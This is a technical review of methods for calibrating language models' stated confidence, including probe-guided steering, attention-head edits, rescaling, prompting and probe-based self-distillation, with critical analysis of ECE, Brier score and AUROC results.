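Miao and Ungar built a pipeline of this kind for three base models. In the first stage, their accuracy probe reads the last token of a prompt that asks the model to solve a problem. They correct the probe's output with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. For example, if validation questions with probe outputs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 had accuracies of 10%, 30% and 20%, the fitted values would be 10%, 25% and 25%. The correction can give two questions the same value but cannot reverse their order. The corrected output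 is the target $\hat{c}_q$.

In the second stage, they steer the model while it rates its confidence, in a separate run from the one in which it solves the problem. On validation questions they try 41 strengths from −2 to 2 and record the average stated confidence $T(\alpha)$ at each. They fit a smooth increasing curve to these averages and read it backwards to find the strength for a new question:

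$$\alpha_q = T^{-1}(\hat{c}_q)$$

In the earlier steering experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence averaged about 29% at a strength of −0.5 and 37% at −0.25, so a target of 33% would require a strength of about −0.38. But these figures are averages across questions. If the model's unsteered rating for a question was 10 points above average and steering preserved that difference, the model would state 43% for that question. Steering can therefore leave some of the error in the original ratings uncorrected.

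On MATH, ECE fell by a factor of about 4.0 in Llama, 10.6 in Mistral and 3.4 in Qwen. The paper's summary of "4–7×" fits only Llama. The table also shows the mean squared gap, which the paper calls the Brier score, and the smallest value a uniform shift could have reached.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after steering | Squared gap before | Best possible with a uniform shift | Squared gap after steering |
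|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | at least 0.062 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | at least 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | at least 0.037 | 0.035 |

The fifth column follows from the formula above. Average overconfidence cannot be larger than ECE, so a uniform shift removes at most the square of ECE from the squared gap. For Llama, that leaves at least 0.084 − 0.149², or 0.062. Steering brought the squared gap well below this, so in Llama it must have added information about individual questions. In Qwen, a uniform shift might have done almost as well as steering.

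For Qwen, steering compares even less favorably with token probability. Token probability had an ECE of 0.750 and a squared gap of 0.583, and it was too high on nearly every question. Subtracting a constant would have reduced the squared gap to between 0.02 and 0.03, lower than that of the steered ratings. In Llama and Mistral, steering still does better than this baseline.

These squared gaps are much smaller than ordinary Brier scores because Miao and Ungar compare confidence with the share of correct solutions in 50 attempts. If a model solves a problem half the time and states 50% confidence, its gap is zero. Its ordinary Brier score would be 0.25, because that score compares the stated confidence with the result of each attempt, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

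The steered confidence is also an average over 50 generated ratings. A user normally sees only one rating, and the paper doesn't show how widely single ratings vary around that average. Because the model rates the problem rather than a particular solution, right and wrong solutions to the same problem get the same estimate. The estimate might help a user decide whether to give the model the problem, but not which of two solutions to accept.

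Miao and Ungar report no AUROC for the pipeline. They also don't compare it with rescaling the unsteered ratings, or with the corrected probe output they use as the target. The second comparison matters more, because steering passes an estimate the researchers already have through a model that may distort it.

### Matching hedging to semantic entropy

Ji and colleagues also steer each question by a different amount, but their target is semantic entropy instead of accuracy, and they change how much the model hedges instead of a number. They call the method Mechanistic Uncertainty Calibration. When their detector flags a likely hallucination, they add the verbal uncertainty feature at a strength of

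$$\alpha(x) = \text{clip}\big(\text{SU}(x) - \text{VU}(x),\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\big)$$

where SU is semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, VU is the doubt the model's answers already express, and "clip" keeps the result between zero and the maximum. If SU is 0.8 and VU is 0.1, the gap is 0.7. If the model already hedges more than its semantic entropy warrants, the strength is zero, so the method never makes a model sound surer. Like semantic entropy itself, the method misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

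The table gives averages over three sets of factual questions, before and after steering. Before steering, practically all the wrong answers were confident.

| Model | Confidently wrong | Wrong but hedged, after steering | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
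| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Ji and colleagues wanted models to express nuanced doubt instead of refusing. But in Llama 3.1 8B, about two thirds of the drop in confident errors came from refusals and only a third from hedged answers. Qwen came closer to the aim, producing more hedged errors than new refusals.

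The new refusals mostly replaced wrong answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals rose by 8.8 points, while wrong answers fell by 6.7 and correct ones by 2.1, so about three quarters of the withheld answers would have been wrong. If answers had been withheld at random, only 40% would have been wrong. The largest rise was in Mistral on PopQA, where refusals went from 15.4% to 43.6%, while wrong answers fell by 25.7 points and correct ones by only 2.5. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a user minds a missing answer compared with a false one.

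Part of the benefit came from simply disturbing the model, in any direction. Ji and colleagues repeated the procedure in Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors of the same size.

| Questions | Confidently wrong, no steering | Random vectors | Verbal uncertainty feature | Feature, with probes replacing sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% | 22.3% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% | 28.5% |
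| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% | 29.7% |

Random vectors produced about three quarters of the reduction on TriviaQA and less than half on NQ-Open and PopQA. The feature clearly matters on the latter two sets, but on TriviaQA most of the reduction seems to come from the detector's selection of which answers to disturb.

The last column shows the results when probes estimate both kinds of uncertainty from the question, which avoids the compute-heavy sampling. On NQ-Open the method still worked well. On TriviaQA it barely improved on no steering. On PopQA it helped less than it did with sampling and more than doubled the doubt expressed in correct answers, from 0.17 to 0.39. As in the pipeline for numerical ratings, the result is limited by the quality of the estimate used to set the steering strength.

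One of the paper's measures of success could make the loss of a correct answer look like an improvement. With steering, the average doubt in Llama's incorrect responses rose from 0.49 to 0.61, while in correct ones it rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. The incorrect group presumably includes refusals, since its average was already near 0.5 before steering, when Llama hedged almost none of its wrong answers. If so, when steering turns a correct answer into a refusal, that response moves to the incorrect group and raises its average doubt.

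Ji and colleagues don't compare their method with a system that uses the same detector but replaces every flagged answer with "I don't know". That comparison would show how useful the hedged answers are.

### Editing attention heads when a probe detects an error

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, provide the AUROC figures that the two methods above lack. Their models solve a mathematics problem and then state whether they are confident, "yes" or "no". A probe reads the hidden state between the answer and this rating, and estimates the probability $p$ that a "yes" would be attached to a wrong answer. If $p$ is at least 0.5, the method rescales the outputs $z_h$ of attention heads in the next four layers:

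$$z'_h = \big(1 + (g_h - 1)\,p\big)\, z_h$$

The researchers learn the coefficients $g_h$ from examples. Training penalises a coefficient if a wrong answer still gets a "yes", or if the preference for "yes" on a right answer falls by more than 30%. For a head with $g_h = 0.4$ and a probe reading of 0.9, the method multiplies the head's output by 0.46. If the probe reading is below 0.5, the method leaves the output unchanged. The intervention cannot damage the answer, because the answer is already written.

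The table shows results on 5,000 problems. Confidence here is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

| Model and method | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no" | Right answers changed from "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no intervention | 0.219 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, adding one fixed vector | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, probe and heads | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
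| Gemma3-4B, no intervention | 0.263 | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma3-4B, adding one fixed vector | 0.262 | 0.768 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma3-4B, probe and heads | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |

The intervention made Qwen3-4B's ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903, which a uniform shift in the ratings can't cause. The 10.8% is a larger loss than it looks, because right answers are more common than wrong ones. If accuracy was about 77%, as the original ECE suggests for a model that nearly always writes "yes", roughly a third of the ratings that changed to "no" belonged to right answers.

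The comparison with ordinary steering is weak. Li and colleagues scaled their fixed vector to a length of at most 8 and applied it at only one layer and one token. It hardly changed the ratings in either direction, but hidden states in Qwen models tend to be long vectors, so the change may have been too small to matter. A stronger vector might have had an effect.

As with the pipeline for numerical ratings, the paper doesn't report how well the probe alone would have scored on these problems. Most likely, the probe supplies the information that raises the AUROC, and the heads carry it to the output. Gemma's results fit this explanation, because the probes separated its right and wrong answers less well and its AUROC rose much less.

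Another result shows that ECE can stay almost the same even when confidence becomes much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When Li and colleagues intervened at an earlier token, the third of six between the answer and the rating, Qwen's ECE rose only from 0.219 to 0.227. But its AUROC fell from 0.665 to 0.382, so wrong answers now tended to get higher confidence than right ones.

### Circuit edits and the constant-confidence test

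Zhao and colleagues change the outputs of the ten components that contribute most to high ratings in each model, at the token just before the model writes its rating. They compare two edits, each applied in the same way to every question. Mean ablation replaces each output with an average from runs in which the prompt contained the true answer instead of the model's wrong one. Steering subtracts a multiple $\alpha$ of the average difference between runs with the wrong answer and runs with the true one, so the outputs still vary between questions.

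Mean ablation reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.570 to 0.018 on PopQA, but only from 0.171 to 0.166 on MMLU.

A model that always states its average accuracy $\bar{o}$ has an ECE of 0, so even an ECE of 0.018 doesn't show that a model's ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score can help check for this. When the rating is always $\bar{o}$, the reliability and resolution terms are both zero and only $\bar{o}\,(1 - \bar{o})$ is left. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% therefore has a Brier score of 0.16. After mean ablation, Llama's Brier score on PopQA was 0.161. If its accuracy was near 20%, the edit had turned an overconfident model into one whose ratings were no more informative than always stating 20%.

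Such a collapse is plausible because mean ablation gives ten important components the same output on every question, which removes whatever they contributed about a particular answer. The averages also come from low-confidence runs, and low confidence happens to suit a task on which the model usually fails.

Steering at moderate strength seems to preserve more.

| Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
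|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

At a strength of 0.5, the Brier score is lower than a constant rating of 20% would get, even though ECE is three times as high as at 0.6. Choosing the strength by ECE alone would therefore favor 0.6, the less informative setting. At higher strengths, the Brier score settles around 0.16, as it would if the ratings were becoming constant.

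Always stating 50% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any task, so it can serve as a baseline for MMLU even when the accuracy is unknown. At best, steering improved Llama's score from 0.265 to 0.242, barely better than that baseline, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 0.310 to 0.263, which is still worse. So steering removed some overconfidence but did not make the ratings informative enough to be useful.

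Zhao and colleagues argue for steering over mean ablation because it is more controllable, and the Brier scores support their argument. They don't report AUROC, which would show how much information the edited ratings still contain. Their reliability curves plot accuracy against stated confidence. On PopQA, Llama's curves move much closer to the ideal diagonal after either steering or mean ablation.

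However, such curves can suggest good calibration even when a model's confidence ratings barely vary. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared stated confidence with an internal signal in Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The two reliability diagrams looked the same on clean images, but the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal signal. All the stated ratings fell in one bin, and a single point on the diagonal looks like good calibration. Reliability curves should therefore include the number of answers in each bin.

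A related study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), found a case in which a nearly uninformative signal had the better ECE. One model's stated confidence stayed near 90% in a setting where the model was right 90% of the time, which gave an ECE of 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56. The internal signal had a worse ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95 on the same answers.

### Comparison with rescaling

Anyone with a few hundred marked answers can correct stated confidence without opening the model. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each rating by a constant, and Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

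$$\text{log-odds}(c') = \frac{\text{log-odds}(c)}{T} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{log-odds}(c') = a\,c + b$$

Zhao and colleagues fitted such corrections on half of their data and tested them on the other half. The table gives ECE.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Best steering | Mean ablation | Platt | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.302 |
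| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.245 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.374 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.021 |

Platt scaling beats both edits in every row, even though the comparison somewhat favors steering, because the researchers chose the best steering strength on the same questions they used for the score. They present circuit edits as a complement to rescaling and don't claim that the edits give the best calibration.

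Temperature scaling does badly in the first three rows because dividing the log-odds by a positive constant can lower a rating of 90% towards 50% but never below it. If a model is right 20% of the time and nearly always states more than 50%, the best temperature moves its ratings close to 50% and leaves a gap of 30 points between confidence and accuracy.

That also gives a rough estimate of accuracy. An ECE of 0.302 after temperature scaling suggests that Llama got about 20% of the PopQA questions right. At that accuracy, mean ablation's Brier score equals that of a constant rating. The same reasoning gives accuracies of about 25% for Llama and 20% for Qwen on NQ-Open. Constant ratings would then have Brier scores of 0.19 and 0.16, and the best steered scores were 0.199 and 0.159. So on NQ-Open, steering apparently made the ratings only about as good as a constant.

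Rescaling has the same problem. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps all ratings in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged even though its ECE is very low. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), various kinds of rescaling cut the ECE of medical image models by 54% to 77% but changed AUROC by about 0.001 on average. Rescaling is therefore the right baseline for steering. If steering does no better than Platt scaling's two-parameter correction, its effect on calibration is probably just a shift.

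Temperature scaling can help more when researchers apply it to token probabilities and then combine these into a confidence score for an answer's meaning, because this may change the order of the scores. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that this method consistently improved a Llama model's Brier scores on the question sets TriviaQA and NQ, but often made them slightly worse on SQuAD.

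### Comparison with prompting

Instructions can also move stated confidence up or down, and they work on models whose activations are not public. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, ask each question under five prompts that range from "very cautious" to "very confident". If the five ratings have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $k$ is the share of the five answers that agree with the most common one, the final confidence is

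$$c = \mu \cdot k \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

Suppose the ratings are 50%, 70%, 90%, 95% and 95%, and four of the five answers agree. The mean is 80%, the standard deviation is about 18 points, and the final confidence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.82, or 52%. The formula can only lower the average rating, which suits overconfident models, and the reduction is largest when the answers or ratings disagree.

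In GPT-3.5, the method reduced average ECE over seven tasks from 0.418 to 0.207. On an object-counting task, AUROC rose from 0.503 to 0.825, so besides shifting the ratings, the method made them better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Much of the added information comes from asking the model several times. Zhou and colleagues compared their method, which uses five different prompts, with repeating the same prompt five times and measuring agreement. In GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning, average AUROC was 0.564 for a single rating, 0.730 for repeated sampling and 0.754 for the five different prompts. Varying the prompts made more difference in LLaMA3, where the corresponding figures were 0.565, 0.652 and 0.745.

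A single cautious instruction can help too. On the counting task, GPT-3.5 originally gave 100% confidence to answers that were right about half the time. When it was told to be very cautious and give low confidence to most answers, its 100% answers were right about 90% of the time and its 10% answers about 10% of the time. The same instruction lowered its confidence much more on some questions than on others. A fixed steering vector might also affect questions unequally, which is another reason to measure AUROC instead of assuming it cannot change.

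Miao and Ungar tested *SteerConf* against their own pipeline on MATH. *SteerConf*'s ECE was 0.463 for Llama, 0.243 for Mistral and 0.195 for Qwen, well above the steered values and, for Llama, much worse than the unsteered rating. But they used 7- and 8-billion-parameter base models, and Zhou and colleagues designed *SteerConf* for larger models that follow instructions. The pipeline also had a probe trained on graded answers to the same kind of problem, while *SteerConf* uses no graded answers. A prompting method followed by Platt scaling would have been a fairer comparison.

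### Tests that would show a real improvement

A simple control would show whether steering improves the confidence ratings on individual questions or only their average. Researchers could compute a steering strength for each question, shuffle the strengths among the questions, and steer again. Shuffling would keep the average shift the same, but the strengths would no longer match the questions. If ECE stayed just as low, its improvement would have come from the average shift. If the Brier score and AUROC got clearly worse, the question-specific strengths would have been contributing information.

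Steering also needs to beat methods that use the same data. For Miao and Ungar's pipeline, these are Platt scaling of the unsteered ratings and using the corrected probe output directly. For the method of Ji and colleagues, the equivalent is declining to answer whenever the detector fires. A steered rating could still be preferable to the probe's output if, for example, the model then used the rating to decide whether to answer, but that would need a separate test of the model's behaviour.

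*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, which ECE and the Brier score would penalise. AUROC shows whether a rating contains information about correctness, but a user who reads "80%" will take the number literally. A study of calibration should therefore also report a Brier score and, for comparison, the score of a constant rating on the same questions. If a model gives several answers to one question, the study should also report AUROC within questions.

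The test questions should also differ from those used to build the method. Miao and Ungar showed that their steering vector transfers from mathematics to other subjects, but they report calibration for the full pipeline only on MATH. For the pipeline to work on other subjects, the probe and the strength curve would have to transfer too. If the probe fails on new questions, steering would make the model state the probe's wrong estimates as its own.

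Thresholds provide a practical version of this test. *Bigger or Cheaper?* set a threshold on an internal signal so that a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model answered 90% of questions about clean images, and 98% of those answers were right. When strong glare was added to the images and the threshold stayed the same, the model answered 65% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. The model declined more questions, but not enough to keep its error rate at 2%. Repeating the experiment with steered confidence would show whether answers rated 80% are still right about as often when the questions change.

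## Using the internal signal without steering

When a probe sets the steering strength for each question, it has already estimated the chance that the answer is right. Showing users that estimate would be simpler than steering the model to state it, so steering is only worthwhile if it has some other benefit.

Only someone who can read the hidden states can compute a separate estimate, which rules out most people who use a model through a text interface. The estimate can also contradict the model's stated confidence. In the York example, a user would see an answer stated with 85% confidence next to an estimate of 66.5%. Researchers have also tried using the internal signal to correct the model's answer probabilities or to train the model to state the estimate in its answer.

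### Correcting answer probabilities

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, use a probe to correct the probabilities a model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. They call the method steering, but their formula changes only the probabilities, not the hidden states.

If the model gives option $j$ the probability $p_j$, the probe learns to predict the remaining error:

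$$r_j = \begin{cases} 1 - p_j & \text{if option } j \text{ is right} \\ -p_j & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model gives many options a probability of 0.7, and 70% of them are right. The errors are then 0.3 in 70% of cases and −0.7 in the rest, so they average zero. For a calibrated model, the probe can therefore predict a nonzero error only if the hidden state contains information that the probability leaves out.

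The researchers append each option to the question, run the model once per option, and average the hidden states over the option's tokens at one layer. A small neural network predicts the errors $\hat{r}_j$. They subtract the mean prediction, so that the corrections sum to zero, and compute

$$p'_j \propto \max\big(p_j + \gamma\,(\hat{r}_j - \bar{r}),\; 0\big)$$

A strength of $\gamma = 1$ worked best. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the predicted errors are −0.15, 0.15, 0 and 0, the corrected probabilities are 0.35, 0.45, 0.1 and 0.1. The model's answer changes from the first option to the second, so the method can improve accuracy as well as calibration.

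Miao and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, all trained to follow instructions. They trained one probe per model on questions about common sense and reading comprehension, then applied each probe unchanged to four other tests. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 60.1% | 70.6% | 0.065 | 0.044 |
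| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 78.4% | 81.9% | 0.303 | 0.083 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 49.4% | 63.8% | 0.154 | 0.098 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 47.2% | 49.1% | 0.128 | 0.043 |

ECE fell in every model on every test. The paper's average accuracy gain of 14% is relative, equal to 7.6 percentage points. On MMLU, with a probe trained on other MMLU questions, accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 points. One likely reason is that the evaluation software scores the wording of each option on some tests and only its letter on others. Choosing the most probable wording is a weak baseline, so it leaves more room for improvement.

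A simpler method may also have achieved some of the calibration gain. On HellaSwag, the models were right 78% of the time, so they can't have been overconfident by more than 22 points on average. An ECE of 0.303 therefore points to underconfidence, which temperature scaling might have corrected, but the paper doesn't include it as a baseline.

CORAL was more accurate in every comparison with inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers attention heads towards truthful answers, but the ITI scores look odd. On Math-MC, ITI's accuracy is 61.4% of the uncorrected accuracy and its ECE is 3.77 times the uncorrected ECE in all three models. Separate runs of three models are unlikely to produce such constant ratios, so these scores are poor evidence that correcting probabilities works better than steering.

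Miao and colleagues also argue that the signal is spread over many features. They ablated 300 sparse autoencoder features one at a time, which changed ECE by about 0.0001 on average. Steering with the 128 most useful features slightly lowered accuracy and raised ECE. These results fit a distributed signal, but the comparison is uneven because ablation changes the network's internal computation, while the probe reads the hidden state and edits the output directly. A feature could predict errors well even if ablating it has no effect. A better test would be to train a probe on a few features and use it to correct the probabilities in the same way.

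### Deciding whether to trust a tool call

A separate confidence estimate is most useful when software has to decide whether to act on a model's output. Many models can write tool calls, which are commands that other programs carry out. If a user asks a model to delete a file called slash.txt and the model writes a command that erases the whole disk, the software could block the command if the estimate is low.

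In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) built such an estimator from how an output develops across the layers. They multiply the hidden states at each layer by the unembedding matrix, as the network normally does only at the end, to get the most likely tokens. In Llama-3-8B, early layers give gibberish, and later ones give fragments related to the request. A separate language model scores how similar each layer's text is to the final output. A classifier then combines these scores with the probability of the tool call to estimate whether the call is right. The idea is that a call that emerges gradually is more likely to be right than one that changes drastically in the last few layers.

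They score the estimates by the decisions that follow from them. A right call earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and making no call earns nothing. With probability $p$ of being right, a call is worth making if

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% if a wrong call loses 1 point and 90% if it loses 9. The test had 750 requests involving 50 tools. The table gives the average points per request using the raw token probability, the same probability rescaled with kernel regression, and MICE with a random forest classifier.

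| Model | Cost 1: raw | Cost 1: rescaled | Cost 1: MICE | Cost 9: raw | Cost 9: rescaled | Cost 9: MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.100 | −0.323 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.129 | 0.000 | 0.072 | −0.579 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.209 | 0.000 | 0.071 | −1.528 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

MICE and the rescaled probability had similar calibration errors, between 0.027 and 0.041. But the rescaled probability stayed so close to the average accuracy that it almost never justified a risky call, while MICE's estimates justified some. The gain at the higher penalty was small, at 0.024 points per request or 18 points over the whole test.

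MICE did worse on tools that weren't in its training data. With a penalty of 9, it scored between −0.008 and −0.068, worse than never making a call. The paper says MICE generalises to new tools, but averaged over all penalties, it beat the rescaled probability in only one of the three models.

MICE also needs a second language model to compare the texts, which Subramani calls very expensive. The later *ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) skips this comparison and gives a random forest the hidden states, averaged over the output's tokens. One version reduces each layer to 20 numbers and combines all the layers.

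ACUTE comes with a new score. An estimator trusts an answer if its estimate exceeds a threshold $u$, and its score at that threshold is

$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right, trusted}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The researchers average this over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Perfect decisions score 1. If a model is right half the time, an estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.75, so only scores above 0.75 improve on that constant estimate. The table shows averages over six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

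| Task | Raw probability | Rescaled probability | ACUTE, 20 numbers per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| APIGen (tool calls) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| SciTLDR (short summaries of papers) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Only the gain on tool calls is large, and calibration error on that task was higher than with rescaling (0.06 against 0.02). The baseline is also weak on tool calls because it starts from the product of all the token probabilities, which is low for any long output. ACUTE added almost nothing for summaries. The study counted a summary as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference, and a model's hidden states may contain little information about that overlap.

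The method needs little data or computation. For tool calls by Gemma 3 12B, most versions of it did better with 25 training examples than the rescaled probability did with 1,000. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, generating a tool call took 15.75 seconds and computing the forest's estimate took 0.07 milliseconds. Subramani and colleagues trained and tested ACUTE on the same task, so these results don't show whether it transfers to other tasks.

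### Training a model to state the probe's estimate

Xi and colleagues use their probe to make training data, so that the model can state a calibrated confidence without the probe. They call the method probe-guided self-distillation, or Probe-SD. Qwen3-14B first answers each of 15,000 trivia questions 20 times, with written reasoning and a stated confidence. The probe estimates the chance that each answer is right, and a program replaces every mention of the stated confidence in the response with that estimate. In the York example, the program changes "85" to "66" both in the reasoning and after the answer, but leaves the wrong answer unchanged.

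The new number may contradict the surrounding words, for example if a response says "definitely true" but now gives a confidence of 35. A second language model therefore rates each response for coherence from 1 to 5, and the researchers keep only responses rated 5, with at most one per question. They then fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these responses. A variant labels each response with the probe's average over all 20 answers to the question.

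They compared this with two other kinds of training. One uses the same procedure but labels each response with the share of the 20 answers that were right. The other, *ConfTuner*, trains the model's final confidence number with a loss based on the Brier score. The table shows results for TriviaQA, which supplied the training questions, and averages across three other sets of factual questions.

| Source of confidence (Qwen3-14B) | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
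|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |
| Trained on share of right answers | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| *ConfTuner* | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD, average per question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

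Rescaling fixed expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA but not on the other sets, where the model is right much less often. Probe-SD did much better on those sets, although training lost part of the probe's calibration. *ConfTuner* was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on those sets. The new confidence numbers in the training data were essential, since fine-tuning on the same kind of responses with the original numbers left ECE at 0.522.

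The average does not show how poorly Probe-SD did on SimpleQA, the hardest set. Training with Probe-SD cut ECE on this set from 0.661 to 0.113, but the model's ratings were still worse than a constant. The model got 7.6% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.105, while always stating 7.6% would have scored 0.070.

The probe's estimates surprisingly make better labels than the share of right answers, even though that share is closer to the model's true accuracy on each training question. Xi and colleagues tested the order of the labels separately from their values. Labels with the probe's order and values from the share of right answers gave an ECE of 0.145 on the other sets, while the reverse combination gave 0.233. They suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking because its hidden states already encode it, whereas it can only memorise the rest of the variation in accuracy.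 The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, especially since the trained model starts from a different version of Qwen3-14B than the one the probe read.

Training also passes the probe's errors on to the models. On exam questions where Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer in every order of the options, the probe gave that answer an average 67% chance of being correct, and the trained models were also confident in it. On mathematics problems from MATH-500, the probe could still rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its probabilities were inaccurate.

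### The failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B

The training data for Probe-SD include many wrong answers with low confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows what can happen without such examples. The study was preregistered, with a stopping rule. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set each question's confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers.

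This filter removed nearly all the low targets. Of the 1,107 remaining questions, most had a target of 95%, so the model could fit the data by always writing 95%. After fine-tuning, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the experiment failed under the registered rule.

The study then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control that shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement depended on the match between questions and targets.

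The rescued model gave nearly all of the 1,000 test answers one of two ratings. It rated 498 answers at 95%, and 77.1% of those were right. It rated another 494 at 5%, and 22.3% of those were right. The ratings were therefore useful for sorting answers, but both were 17 or 18 points too extreme, probably because 85% of the training questions had either no right answers or ten. Accuracy was 49.7%, as low as in the failed run, so the false answers in the training data can't have caused the drop in accuracy.

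The study calls its targets self-consistency, which usually means agreement among sampled answers, but it counts right answers, which requires an answer key. A user who doesn't know the answer therefore can't obtain the AUROC of 0.999 that the study reports for ten samples. A probe on the original model's hidden states reached 0.837 at the best position, which is a more realistic target for the stated confidence.

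A follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), replaced these targets with a probe's estimates and tested eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The method also worked on two sets of factual questions not used in training, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834. The paper reports an ECE of 0.042, but only after Platt scaling.

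### Access, cost and transfer

The table compares the main ways to use a probe's estimate. The row on steering refers to Miao and Ungar's pipeline for numerical ratings.

| Method | Access needed to answer a question | Extra computation per answer | Tests on new kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the probe's estimate | Read hidden states | Almost none | ECE of 0.06 on three factual sets |
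| Correct probabilities (CORAL) | Read hidden states and probabilities | One run per option | ECE fell on all four tests |
| Train the model (Probe-SD) | Text only | None | ECE of 0.11 on the same factual sets |
| Steer to the probe's estimate | Change hidden states | A second run for the rating | Vector tested, full pipeline not |

Whoever fine-tunes a model has its weights and could instead run the probe and send its estimate with each answer, which weakens access as an argument for training. For Qwen3-14B, running the probe would have given better-calibrated confidence on new questions than Probe-SD did. Training makes more sense when others will run the model with software that handles only text, or when the model must take its confidence into account as it continues writing.

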